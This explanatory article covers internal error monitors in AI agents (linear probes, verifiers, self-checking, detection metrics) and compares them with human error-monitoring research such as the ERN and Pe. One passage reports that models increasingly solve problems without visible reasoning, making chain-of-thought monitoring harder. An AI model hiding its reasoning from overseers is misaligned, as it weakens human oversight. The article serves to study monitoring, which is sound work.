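# Internal error monitors in AI agents and how they compare with human performance monitoring

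## What is an internal error monitor?

An internal error monitor is a part of an AI agent that checks the agent's work as it runs and can trigger a response when it detects a possible error. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that takes a series of steps towards a goal, often using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. The agent's output at each step becomes part of its input at the next, so an early mistake can cause errors in every later step.

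An agent drawing up a travel budget in 20 steps might, at step 3, add a fare of 327 to a hotel bill of 471 and write 898 instead of 798. Nothing crashes, the remaining 17 steps use 898, and the finished budget looks as plausible as a correct one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) describes the same pattern in agents that write software, where a wrong diagnosis of a bug at the first turn constrains every later repair. The cause is hard to find afterwards because, according to *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, the chain behind a wrong final answer may run to dozens of steps, and running the agent again tends to reproduce the error.

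A monitor could catch the slip in three ways. It could read the network's internal state just before the digits appear, or check the written step, "327 + 471 = 898". The system could also show the sum to the same model again and ask whether it is right.

The actor is the part of the system that produces the answer or action being judged. Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers a neural network computes at each layer while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as "this answer is wrong", from activations. A critique head is an extra output of the actor's own network that evaluates the work so far, alongside the ordinary output that continues the text. A verifier is a model or module that scores an answer, or each step towards it, for correctness. It usually works from the trace, which is the written record of one attempt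 at a task. The same model can also be given another prompt to check its own work, which requires no added components.

Besides arithmetic mistakes, agents make errors specific to their work, such as sending an invalid command to a tool. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) treats this as a different reliability problem from a factual error in ordinary text. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on a network's middle layers flagged faulty tool calls, including types of error absent from their training examples.

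### Inside and outside the agent

Other checks on the budget sit outside the agent. A software test could recompute 327 + 471 and compare the results. This is the best check available for a sum because it doesn't depend on any model's reading of the problem, but somebody has to write the test, and there is no obvious test for a step such as "pick the hotel that suits this client". A human reviewer can judge the hotel, but can't review every step of every run. A separate model can read far more than a person can, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) says it is common practice for one language model to review another's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

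An internal monitor can use states that never appear in the agent's output, and it can intervene before the agent carries out a step, but it often shares a network or a training history with the actor it monitors. The boundary between internal and external monitors is not sharp. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a "Graph Debugger", a separate module that checks an agent's intended action in light of its recent steps and flags likely errors before execution. It counts as internal because it runs inside the agent's loop and its warnings feed into the agent's next decision. A verifier in the same position also counts, but a model that reads the logs for somebody else does not.

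Interest in internal signals has grown partly because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what a model computes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests solved problems that take them about 6 minutes. The trend will probably continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction by the underlying models, which developers are already trying to improve.

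### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −3 becomes 0.05.

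In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models that Goel and colleagues studied, h has 4,096 entries at each of 32 layers. They trained a separate probe at every layer, kept the one that best distinguished errors from correct cases, and left the language model unchanged. They chose a linear probe because it can succeed only if the two kinds of case already lie on different sides of a flat boundary in the space of activations, whereas a more complex classifier might compute the answer itself.

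Training also needs examples already labeled "error" or "correct", which researchers obtain in different ways. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used the model's own mistakes. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three-digit additions and recorded its activations at the equals sign. They then compared the first digit of its answer, where most of its errors occurred, with the first digit of the true sum. On 800 queries, half of which the model got wrong, most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 80 to 90% on sums inside the written reasoning for word problems. Several of these detectors were more complex than the formula above. Some paired two probes, one for the digit the model was about to write and one for the true digit, and flagged an error when the two disagreed.

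Goel and colleagues inserted the errors themselves instead. They used a program to write 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced a correct intermediate result with a wrong one, such as a number that was one too high, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. They paired each corrupted version with a correct one. The resulting labels are exact and take no extra work, but the researchers made up the mistakes, and a model's natural mistakes may produce different internal states.

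Probes can also be trained on labels that have little to do with whether an answer is correct. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained some of their probes to predict whether a model would accept or reject its own answer when asked to check it. Such a probe can predict the model's verdicts almost perfectly even if those verdicts are wrong.

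### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can go wrong by letting an error pass, which is a miss, or by flagging a correct step, which is a false alarm. Suppose a probe scores ten steps, five wrong and five correct:

| Steps | Probe's scores |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe catches four of the five errors and raises one false alarm, on the correct step that scored 0.65. A threshold of 0.68 would remove the false alarm, but the probe would then miss two errors.

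AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 25 pairs of one wrong step and one correct step. The wrong step scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88.

Psychologists more often split performance into sensitivity, written d', and response criterion, written c. Let H be the share of errors that the monitor flags and F the share of correct steps that it flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

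d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, H is 0.8 and F is 0.2, so z(H) is 0.84, z(F) is −0.84, d' is 1.68 and c is 0. Sensitivity (d') describes how well the monitor distinguishes errors from correct steps. The criterion (c) describes its bias toward or against raising an alarm. Zero means no bias, and a positive value means a bias against raising one.

Two monitors with similar sensitivity can miss very different shares of errors. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B, a larger Google model, answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, whereas the made-up probe missed a fifth of the errors. Its d' was 1.67, practically the same as the probe's, but its criterion differed, at 1.34 towards accepting the answer. (The paper prints this as −1.34 because it counts "yes" as the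 response. Its "false alarm" is a wrong answer accepted, which is a miss in the terms used above.)

When errors are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. In the travel budget example, where one step in 20 is wrong, the made-up probe would raise an average of 0.8 correct alarms and 3.8 false ones per run. If the agent stopped to redo a step after every alarm, it would mostly redo steps that were already correct.

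An AUROC also means little unless the reader knows which two groups it compares. The probes of Goel and colleagues scored above 0.98 at telling corrupted problems from clean ones, while the best signal from the models' output probabilities reached only 0.69. But when the same probes were used to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer that the model would otherwise have got right, their AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level. All five models were small by current standards, and the errors were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger agents.

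### Four requirements

To be useful to an agent, a monitor must meet four conditions in addition to having a high AUROC. It can meet some of the four and fail the others.

To rank another answer above the one given, an internal error monitor needs information that the actor did not use. Kumaran and colleagues take this argument from decision neuroscience. If a model always writes its most probable answer and it wrote 898, the signal that picked 898 ranks it above every alternative, so consulting that signal again can never favour 798. In a second-order model, confidence comes from a signal partly independent of the one that made the choice, which is also how some theories explain why people notice their own slips without being told. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to failing to recall a name but still recognising that the name that came to mind is wrong. The actor's own signal can still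 help identify doubtful answers. In their data, the probability that Gemma assigned to its answer predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the confidence it stated in words, at 0.74.

The monitor must also compare the action with a standard. For the sum, the standard is 798; for a tool command, it is the format the tool accepts; for the whole budget, it might be the client's spending limit. Without such a comparison, an alarm may only reflect a hard problem or an unusual number. This is why Goel and colleagues matched each corrupted problem with a clean version of equal difficulty. They point out that the two versions still differ in the planted number, so a probe could respond to its size or units. Sun and colleagues come closer to an explicit comparison with their paired probes, one of which estimates the true digit. They think that probe is more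 likely to refine partial, noisy information about the sum than to find a clean copy of the right answer.

Detecting an error is useful only if the signal reaches something that can change behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists automated safeguards and human review as possible responses to an alarm. Inside an agent, the response can be more direct. Goel and colleagues tried telling the system to recheck its work, having it retry the previous step, and generating several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest error score. These responses are not automatic. The four models that they ran without extended reasoning wrote no hedging language in any of 258 traces each, although a probe could detect the corruption from their activations almost perfectly.

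Finally, the monitor must not fail whenever the actor fails. Engineers call a failure common-mode when one cause defeats both a system and its safeguard. If the agent had the arithmetic right but wrongly believed that the client's limit was 900, the same model checking the budget would probably hold the same belief and approve it. New information about the sum would not help, because the error is in the limit that both the agent and the monitor apply. Tests with planted errors can hide this weakness. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma wrong answers that another model had written, its d' ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for absurd ones, against 1.67 for its own answers. Part of that difference must come from how plausible the answers were. But the monitor has to catch the agent's own mistakes, which are, almost by definition, ones that looked right to the agent.

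## How do people detect their own errors?

People often notice their own slips within a fraction of a second. In the 1960s the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt began to measure this ability. His volunteers watched for signals and pressed the matching key as fast as they could, hitting a wrong key on about 5% of trials. Nothing on the display marked these errors, but when Rabbitt asked the volunteers to correct them, they corrected most. As Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq point out in *Errors and Action Monitoring* (2020), the corrections were faster than even the quickest kind of correct response, a repeat of the previous one. Reacting to something new on the display would have taken longer, so the volunteers must have relied on an internal signal.

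That signal has to arise very early. In one later experiment that Vidal and colleagues review, volunteers took an average of 382 milliseconds (ms) to respond correctly and 314 ms to make an error, but only another 179 ms to correct the error. A muscle starts to contract at least 70 ms before the key registers a press, so the corrective movement was typically under way about 110 ms after the mistake.

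Reporting an error takes longer than correcting it. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, describe a study in which Rabbitt asked young adults to press a separate key whenever they noticed an error. They reported 79% of their errors and took about 700 ms to report one, compared with roughly 250 ms to correct one. When the next stimulus appeared only 150 ms after the error, the detection rate fell to 56%. People also correct errors even when told not to, and some corrections follow the error within 20 ms, which is too soon to have noticed the error and then reacted. A correction therefore doesn't prove that the person detected the error.

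Rabbitt's explanation was that evidence keeps arriving after a hasty response. He compared the process to a committee that acts before all its members have voted: "as subsequent votes come in, a more accurate consensus will accumulate". If this is right, people should correct fewer errors when the stimulus disappears sooner, because they have less evidence left to process. Rabbitt and a colleague tested this in 1981 and found that people corrected a larger share of their errors when the stimulus stayed in view longer.

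Psychologists now often write the idea as a running total:

v(t + 1) = v(t) + δ + noise

Suppose a person decides by adding up noisy evidence, and responds when the total reaches +10 for the correct response or −10 for the wrong one. The stimulus adds 1 to the total per step on average, a rate called the drift. Noise can carry the total to −10 and trigger the wrong key, but the drift continues after the response, so about ten steps later the total is back near zero and heading for +10. After a correct response, the same drift pushes the total further in the direction already chosen. According to Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, this difference explains why people who change their minds mostly change from wrong to right.

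The explanation works for errors made in haste, but not for errors caused by misunderstanding the task. When someone has misunderstood the task, the evidence they accumulate tends to favour the wrong answer, so more evidence only makes them more confident in it.

### The flanker task and two brain signals

Most later research uses the flanker task. A row of letters appears, and the volunteer presses one key if the middle letter is H and another if it is S, ignoring the letters on either side. These flanking letters may match the middle one, as in HHHHH, or correspond to the other key, as in SSHSS. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen ran a version with 16 people, who made errors on 2.1% of trials with matching flankers and 18.7% of those with conflicting flankers. Errors were faster than correct responses, averaging 313 ms compared with 386 ms, as Rabbitt's explanation predicts.

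Electrodes on the scalp pick up two signals when people make such errors. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip in voltage over the front of the scalp. It begins around the time of the key press, often slightly before, and peaks within about 100 ms (56 ms in the experiment just described). The error positivity (Pe) is a later wave, further back on the head, that peaks 200 to 400 ms after the error. The ERN occurs with mistakes made with the eyes, hands, feet or voice, so it can't be a by-product of one kind of movement.

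Yeung and Summerfield link the ERN to correcting errors and the Pe to detecting them. The ERN is larger when people correct an error quickly, but it can be as large for unnoticed errors as for noticed ones. The Pe appears only when people notice the error. In one experiment they describe, volunteers made difficult brightness judgements under time pressure and then said whether each judgement was right. The experimenters varied the payments to make people more or less willing to report an error. The size of the Pe varied with these reports, both from trial to trial and between payment schemes, but the size of the ERN did not. The volunteers seemed to apply a movable threshold to a graded signal, much like the threshold on a probe's score. However, *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* describes the evidence on the ERN and awareness as mixed, so the two waves may not differ as sharply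 as this account suggests.

### Conflict between two responses

Researchers still disagree about what the ERN measures. In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, registers conflict between incompatible responses. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen then developed this into a theory of error detection. Their simulated network has one unit for each response. Each unit becomes more active as the letters support its response, the two units inhibit each other, and the first to reach a threshold triggers its key. The conflict between them is

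conflict = k × a₁ × a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations and k depends on how strongly the units inhibit each other. An activation below zero counts as zero. With k set to 1, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30. The total activation is almost the same in both cases (1.0 and 1.1), but the conflict more than triples because both responses are now strongly active.

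The same formula gives a different time course on correct and mistaken trials. The made-up activations below are for the stimulus SSHSS, where H is the right answer:

| Moment | Correct trial: H, S | Conflict | Error trial: H, S | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the key press | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.05 |
| At the key press | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Shortly after | 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.30 |
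| Later | 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.08 |

On the correct trial, the flankers activate S for a while, but H suppresses it before the response, so the conflict comes early. On the error trial, S reaches the threshold while H is barely active. The network keeps processing the middle letter, so H rises while S is still active, and the conflict peaks after the key press.

In the simulations, the extra conflict on error trials peaked 80 ms after the response, about when the ERN does. The theory also implies that a similar signal should precede correct responses to conflicting letters. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen found a candidate in the N2, another negative dip over the same part of the scalp, which peaked 88 ms before the key press. The N2 came 144 ms before the ERN, and the simulation produced the same gap, although nobody had adjusted it to fit these recordings. But the simulation did not reproduce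 the difference in size between the two signals, with the real ERN about twice as large as the N2, and its signals lasted too long.

The theory can also explain why the ERN is larger after errors on HHHHH than on SSHSS, a result that at first seemed to contradict it because SSHSS is the stimulus with conflicting letters. Every letter in HHHHH supports the correct response, so after an error that response becomes active faster and conflicts more strongly with the wrong one.

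A monitor built on this principle would raise an alarm whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold. It would not need an explicit copy of the correct answer to compare with the response, because continued processing activates the correct answer. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen tested such a monitor on simulated trials that favoured accuracy over speed. One threshold caught 75% of errors and gave false alarms on only 4.5% of correct trials. Because the network made just 90 errors in 1,000 trials, the monitor raised 68 true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 62% of its alarms were correct.

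The false alarms came from conflict left over from before the response. When the researchers had the monitor wait briefly before measuring conflict, it caught 95% of the errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. In another simulation, with more errors and a wait of about 100 ms, it caught 92%, and over 80% of its alarms were correct. Rabbitt's volunteers detected 80 to 95% of their errors when they had enough time, and 7 to 9% of their error reports were false. The simulations show that conflict carries enough information to detect errors but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that people use it.

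Some findings don't fit the conflict account. A dip much like the ERN appears when people receive bad news about an outcome, even if they have made no response and so have no competing responses to detect. The brain-imaging evidence is also ambiguous. Activity in the medial frontal cortex, the inner part of the frontal lobes that includes the anterior cingulate, is higher on trials with conflict, but it also rises with response time, and trials with conflict take longer. *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex* argues that time on task fits the data better than conflict does.

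### Worse than expected

In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the ERN is a learning signal, which would explain why bad news produces something similar. Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues (2005), in *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks*, turned the proposal into a fuller simulation. It borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and punishments. An actor chooses the response, while a critic predicts how well things will turn out. The critic sends a signal whenever its prediction changes or a reward arrives. In a simplified form that ignores any discount on later rewards,

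signal = reward + value now − value a moment ago

Suppose the person sees an H and the value is 0.8 because things look promising. The critic has learned from experience to give the combination "H on the screen, S key pressed" a value of −1. As soon as the person commits to the S key, before any feedback, the signal is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. In the theory, the critic is located in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and cells that release dopamine carry its signal to the anterior cingulate cortex. A negative signal there frees motor neurons from inhibition, which produces the ERN.

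Somebody new to the task doesn't yet know which key goes with which letter. The combination of H and the S key has no particular value, so the drop comes only when feedback shows that the response was wrong. As the person learns the rule, the drop should move earlier, to the response. Yeung and Summerfield report that Holroyd and Coles saw the ERN shift this way. The drug evidence points the same way, though less directly. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, enlarges the ERN, and alcohol shrinks it. Results in Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system, have been inconsistent.

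The theory has more trouble with correct responses. It gives no reason for the anterior cingulate to be active when somebody hesitates between two keys and then presses the right one, since nothing has gone worse than expected. The 2002 simulation of the flanker task also left out the hard part, error detection, because Holroyd and Coles labeled each response as correct or incorrect for the model. In the 2005 version, the critic detected errors from the actor's developing interpretation of the letters and its choice of response. It did so fast enough to match the timing of the ERN, and the model used the error signal to slow the next response.

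Conflict and learning could be parts of one process. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen suggest that conflict may reveal the error and a dopamine signal may then help the person learn from it. But on its own, a critic that depends on past outcomes will be of limited use on a kind of mistake that is new to it.

### Comparing a command with a prediction

A simpler idea is that the brain compares the response a person made with the one they intended. The review *Cognitive Control* defines error monitoring in roughly this way and gives the example of pouring tea into a tomato can. Early researchers explained the ERN as the result of such a comparison, and they assumed that the intended response emerges from further processing of the stimulus. If so, the brain could not detect a mismatch until the intended response had overtaken the wrong one, but Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen cite recordings in which the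 ERN began well before then.

In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of error monitoring in human and non-human primates*, Fu, Sajad and colleagues (2023) propose that the brain avoids the delay by using a prediction instead of further processing. When the brain selects an action, it sends a command towards the muscles and a copy of that command back to the frontal cortex. There a forward model, a circuit that predicts actions or their results, has already predicted the action that would serve the person's goal. If the predicted action is pressing the H key but the command is to press the S key, the mismatch produces an error signal. The comparison doesn't have to wait for the finger to move or for the person to feel it move. As evidence, they cite a patient without sensory feedback whose error-related negativity (ERN) was largely normal, and the finding that damage to the parts of the thalamus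 that probably relay the copy abolishes the ERN.

The brain can also measure conflict by comparing the same copy with the prediction for the tempting but wrong action. If the person resisted that action, the two differ, which marks the response as one that was correct but took effort. The theory therefore explains some of the activity on correct trials that the reinforcement-learning account does not.

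Fu and colleagues' theory allows a person's brain to predict the right action even as the person takes the wrong one, because the action is chosen elsewhere, in a competition that runs through the basal ganglia. A habit or a hasty impulse could win that competition while the frontal cortex holds the correct prediction. This is plausible, but they say that many of the theory's predictions remain untested. The comparison also depends on the rule behind the prediction, so someone who wrongly believes that H goes with the S key will predict the S key, press it and get no error signal.

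### The second-order model

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, leave the brain circuits aside and work out what information an evaluator needs in order to find an error at all. In their model, something moves either right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). The actor receives a noisy sample of the evidence, X_act, and answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" otherwise. An evaluator, which may be part of the same person, has its own sample, X_conf, and knows which answer a the actor gave. Its confidence is the probability that the answer was correct:

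z = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

The evaluator detects an error when z is below 0.5, meaning that the other answer is more likely by its estimate. How often this happens depends on the noise in each sample and on ρ, the correlation between the samples.

If the samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, they are the same number. Suppose the movement is to the left but both samples come out at 0.3. The actor wrongly answers "right". With a noise level (standard deviation) of 1, and both directions equally likely beforehand, the evaluator calculates

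P(right | 0.3) = 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.3)) = 0.65

and is 65% confident in a wrong answer. A different sample wouldn't help. Any positive number makes the actor answer "right" and also makes "right" the more probable answer, and any negative number does the same for "left". The evaluator's confidence can fall to 0.5 but never below it, so it can have doubts about an answer but can never conclude that the answer is wrong.

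Now suppose the actor's and evaluator's samples are independent, and the evaluator's is −1.2. Based on that sample alone, the odds of "right" are e^(−2.4), or about 0.09 to 1. The actor's answer is also evidence, because the actor is correct 84% of the time at this noise level. Its answer of "right" multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3. The odds become 0.48 to 1 and the confidence 0.32, so the evaluator detects the error.

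Rabbitt's late votes are a special case in which the evaluator keeps the actor's sample and adds another. If the actor's sample is 0.3 and the new one is −1.0, the total is −0.7 and confidence falls to 0.20. The second signal can therefore come from the same part of the brain a moment later, as long as new evidence has arrived by then.

When Fleming and Daw raised the correlation between the actor's and evaluator's samples while holding the noise in both constant, the evaluator became worse at telling correct answers from errors. An evaluator with a precise and partly independent sample, however, could judge the actor's answers better than the actor's performance would suggest.

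Unlike simpler models, this one predicts that people judge their accuracy better after responding than before, because the answer is itself evidence. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment on anagrams. Volunteers who decided whether a word was the solution and then rated their confidence distinguished their right and wrong answers better than those who gave the rating first. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same advantage in two further experiments. The model also predicts lower confidence after a response, but the evidence for this is weaker. The drop wasn't statistically significant in the anagram study, and it appeared in only one of the two later experiments.

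Other familiar findings don't help to choose between models. For example, confidence usually rises with the strength of the evidence when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong, but Fleming and Daw show that even a model with a single shared sample produces this pattern. Their own model is flexible enough to reproduce good self-evaluation, poor self-evaluation or none, depending on how the noise and the correlation are set, and it doesn't explain when an ERN should occur. Its most useful result is the negative one about a shared signal, which holds regardless of how the brain works.

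### What single neurons show

An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of many cells, so it can't show whether the same neurons respond to conflict and to errors. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures, and researchers can then record individual neurons while the patients perform a task. *Single-Neuron Correlates of Error Monitoring and Post-Error Adjustments* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from patients doing the Stroop task, in which they see a color word such as "red" printed in green and have to name the ink color. It describes "error neurons" whose response to a mistake varied from trial to trial with the size of the error-related negativity (ERN) inside the brain. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that these were largely different cells from those that signalled conflict shortly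 after the word appeared.

This is a problem for the conflict theory, which explains the N2 and the ERN as one signal at two different times. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen had estimated that the two dips originated about a centimetre apart, close enough to share a source, but separate cells in one small area would give the same result. Fu and colleagues add in their 2023 review that different neurons signal conflict before and after a response. Conflict after the response could still help drive the error neurons, but a single detector that runs throughout the trial now looks unlikely.

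The recordings fit the comparison theory better, although Fu and colleagues designed the theory with such data in mind. Some error neurons fire more after errors than after correct responses, and others fire less. According to the theory, the first group responds when the command and the prediction differ, and the second when they match. In humans, about 74% of error neurons in the cingulate cortex fire more after errors, as do about 60% of those in the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), which lies just above it.

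The evidence for the reinforcement learning theory is mixed. *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* reports that separate groups of neurons in macaque monkeys respond to errors and to rewards. Fu and colleagues add that in one area that helps control eye movements, only the error neurons predict the size of the ERN. In the monkeys' cingulate cortex, however, many error neurons also respond when an expected reward fails to arrive, as Holroyd and Coles's theory would suggest. Recording from frontal and dopamine neurons at the same time could help test the theory. If the dopamine neurons signal the error first, Holroyd and Coles are probably right about where the ERN comes from. If the frontal neurons signal it first, that would support the comparison theory.

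Within the frontal cortex, the error signal appears first in the pre-SMA and then in the cingulate cortex. The delay was about 50 ms in the 2018 recordings, but the 2023 review gives times of about 100 and 130 ms after the response, so the exact delay is uncertain. In simultaneous recordings from the cingulate cortex and the supplementary motor area, which lies just behind the pre-SMA, the cingulate signal occurred only if the signal in the supplementary motor area had come first. Fu and colleagues infer that the pre-SMA and supplementary motor area detect the error and that the cingulate cortex uses this information to adjust behaviour.

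One such adjustment is post-error slowing, people's tendency to respond more slowly after a mistake. *Representations of Action Monitoring and Cognitive Control by Single Neurons* reports that coordination between error neurons and the ERN in the cingulate cortex predicted this slowing, but coordination in the pre-SMA did not. So the brain can register an error without the change in behaviour that usually follows. Vidal and colleagues conclude that an error briefly disrupts whatever comes next, making people both slower and less accurate, and that they become more cautious only after a longer pause.

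A study published in *Science* in 2022 tested whether the same neurons monitor different tasks. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Reveals How the Brain Says ‘Oops!’*, patients did the Stroop task and another in which they saw three digits, such as 1-2-2, and pressed the button for the one that differed. Neurons that signalled errors, conflict and the likelihood of conflict were intermixed, some active in only one task and others in both. From the group's combined activity, the researchers could decode both a general error signal and task-specific information. Such a general signal would help a person notice mistakes in an unfamiliar task. But both tasks involve suppressing a strong habit and answering quickly, so the results provide little evidence about whether the same cells would respond to a flaw in an argument or a plan.

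### From key presses to longer actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from choices that take less than a second and have one clearly correct answer. Yeung and Summerfield stress how much this leaves out, giving the example of a cyclist on a winding lane who constantly makes small adjustments to the handlebars and brakes. Most theories of error detection assume that people evaluate a decision after it ends, but the cyclist's steering has no clear point where deciding stops and evaluation starts.

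Even in the laboratory, the moment of an error is hard to pinpoint. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong key twitches before the person presses the right one, and these partial errors produce a brain signal like the one after a full error. Yeung and Summerfield take this as a sign that people monitor an action continuously as it unfolds, whereas most models treat monitoring as a single check at the end.

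Longer activities also have goals at several levels. Turning left at a fork completes one choice, but it is only a step towards the destination, and whether it was a mistake may depend on roads the cyclist hasn't reached yet. People seem to take these levels into account, since they treat two equally large slips differently if only one affects the overall result. Yeung and Summerfield say little is known about how they do this. In the travel budget example, the research described here applies best to a person who means to type 798, types 898 and notices the slip at once. It applies much less well to someone who picks an unsuitable hotel at step 3 and has no reason to doubt the choice until step 20.

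## When does human error monitoring fail?

People can correct an error without noticing it, notice an error without producing the usual early brain signal, and slow down after an error without doing any better. These failures occur even in quick laboratory tasks, where human error monitoring works best.

### Errors that people correct without noticing

The clearest examples involve eye movements. In the antisaccade task, a circle flashes on one side of a screen and the volunteer has to look at the opposite side. The flash attracts the eyes automatically, so people often look towards it first. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, gave this task to 15 students. At the end of each trial, the students pressed the space bar if they thought their eyes had first gone the wrong way. Their eyes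 did go the wrong way first on 18.6% of trials. The students corrected about 97% of these errors with a second eye movement but reported only 40% of them.

In one antisaccade experiment, people corrected unnoticed errors faster than noticed ones, after an average of 200 ms compared with 314 ms. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* describes another antisaccade experiment, in which people noticed about half of their errors. They corrected 93% of the unnoticed errors but only 64% of the noticed ones. So people don't need to notice an error to correct it. Slow correction may even make them more likely to notice the error, because their eyes stay in the wrong place longer.

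Nieuwenhuis and colleagues mention two possible reasons why people miss these errors. First, reflexive eye movements arise mostly in structures below the cortex, and people are often unaware of activity there. Second, the brain seems to specify a deliberate eye movement by its end position. That position is the same whether the eye starts from the centre or from the wrong side, so people may not notice the extra distance of a correction.

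How many errors people notice depends heavily on the task. *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task* reports that people noticed 81% of their errors in a go/no-go task, where they had to respond to most stimuli but hold back for some. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, volunteers noticed 58% of their errors when judging whether numbers were above or below 55 while also watching for repeated numbers and two special ones. Yeung and Summerfield point out that when poor evidence makes a judgement hard, people are often unsure of their answer but rarely certain that it was wrong.

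Human error monitoring also depends on the kind of error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study that distinguished slips, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which a person correctly carries out the wrong plan. The error-related negativity (ERN) followed slips but not mistakes.

### Does the early signal depend on awareness?

The antisaccade study fits the pattern described earlier. The ERN was about equally large whether or not people noticed the error, while the error positivity (Pe) was much smaller, but still present, after unnoticed errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that one process registers the error and a separate, later process makes the person aware of it.

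The equal ERNs are weaker evidence than they seem. A study of 15 people could easily miss a modest difference. Asking people to press a button only when they notice an error may also discourage them from reporting doubtful cases, and some of the "unnoticed" errors were probably partly noticed. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest that such partial awareness explains the small remaining Pe.

Luu, Flaisch and Tucker (2000), in *Medial frontal cortex in action monitoring*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that the ERN occurs only when people are aware of an error. In their experiment, people had to respond before a deadline, and the ERN grew steadily the later they responded. Luu and colleagues assumed that people become more aware of being late as the delay grows. But a later response is also a bigger error, so the larger ERN could reflect either awareness or the size of the error.

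In a study described by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, Scheffers and Coles made the letters in a flanker task hard to see and asked people to rate the accuracy of each response. The ERN followed these ratings rather than the true accuracy. It was large after correct responses that people were sure were wrong, and small after errors that they were sure were correct. Misread letters offer a simpler explanation for what looks like strong evidence that the ERN is linked to awareness. Someone who misreads an S as an H judges the response against the wrong standard, which would distort both the ERN and the later rating.

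Some later studies found a larger ERN after noticed errors even when the stimuli were easy to see. In the number task, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis but reached it when the researchers controlled for the time people had to prepare. The researchers also trained a classifier on scalp recordings to predict whether a person had noticed an error, much as others train a probe on a language model's activations. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did best about 258 ms after the response, when the Pe occurs. *Error awareness and the insula*, a review, also concludes that the ERN can vary with awareness. Most plausibly, the ERN can contribute to awareness but doesn't guarantee it.

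### Noticing an error without the early signal

People can also notice errors when the ERN is missing. *Errors can elicit an error positivity* (Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser, 2018) showed this with a flanker task that had three response keys. The middle letter and the flanking letters always called for different keys, so pressing the flankers' key was always wrong. A third of trials had no middle letter. Someone who pressed the flankers' key on such a trial could know the response was wrong without knowing which of the other two keys was right. These errors produced a clear Pe but no ERN.

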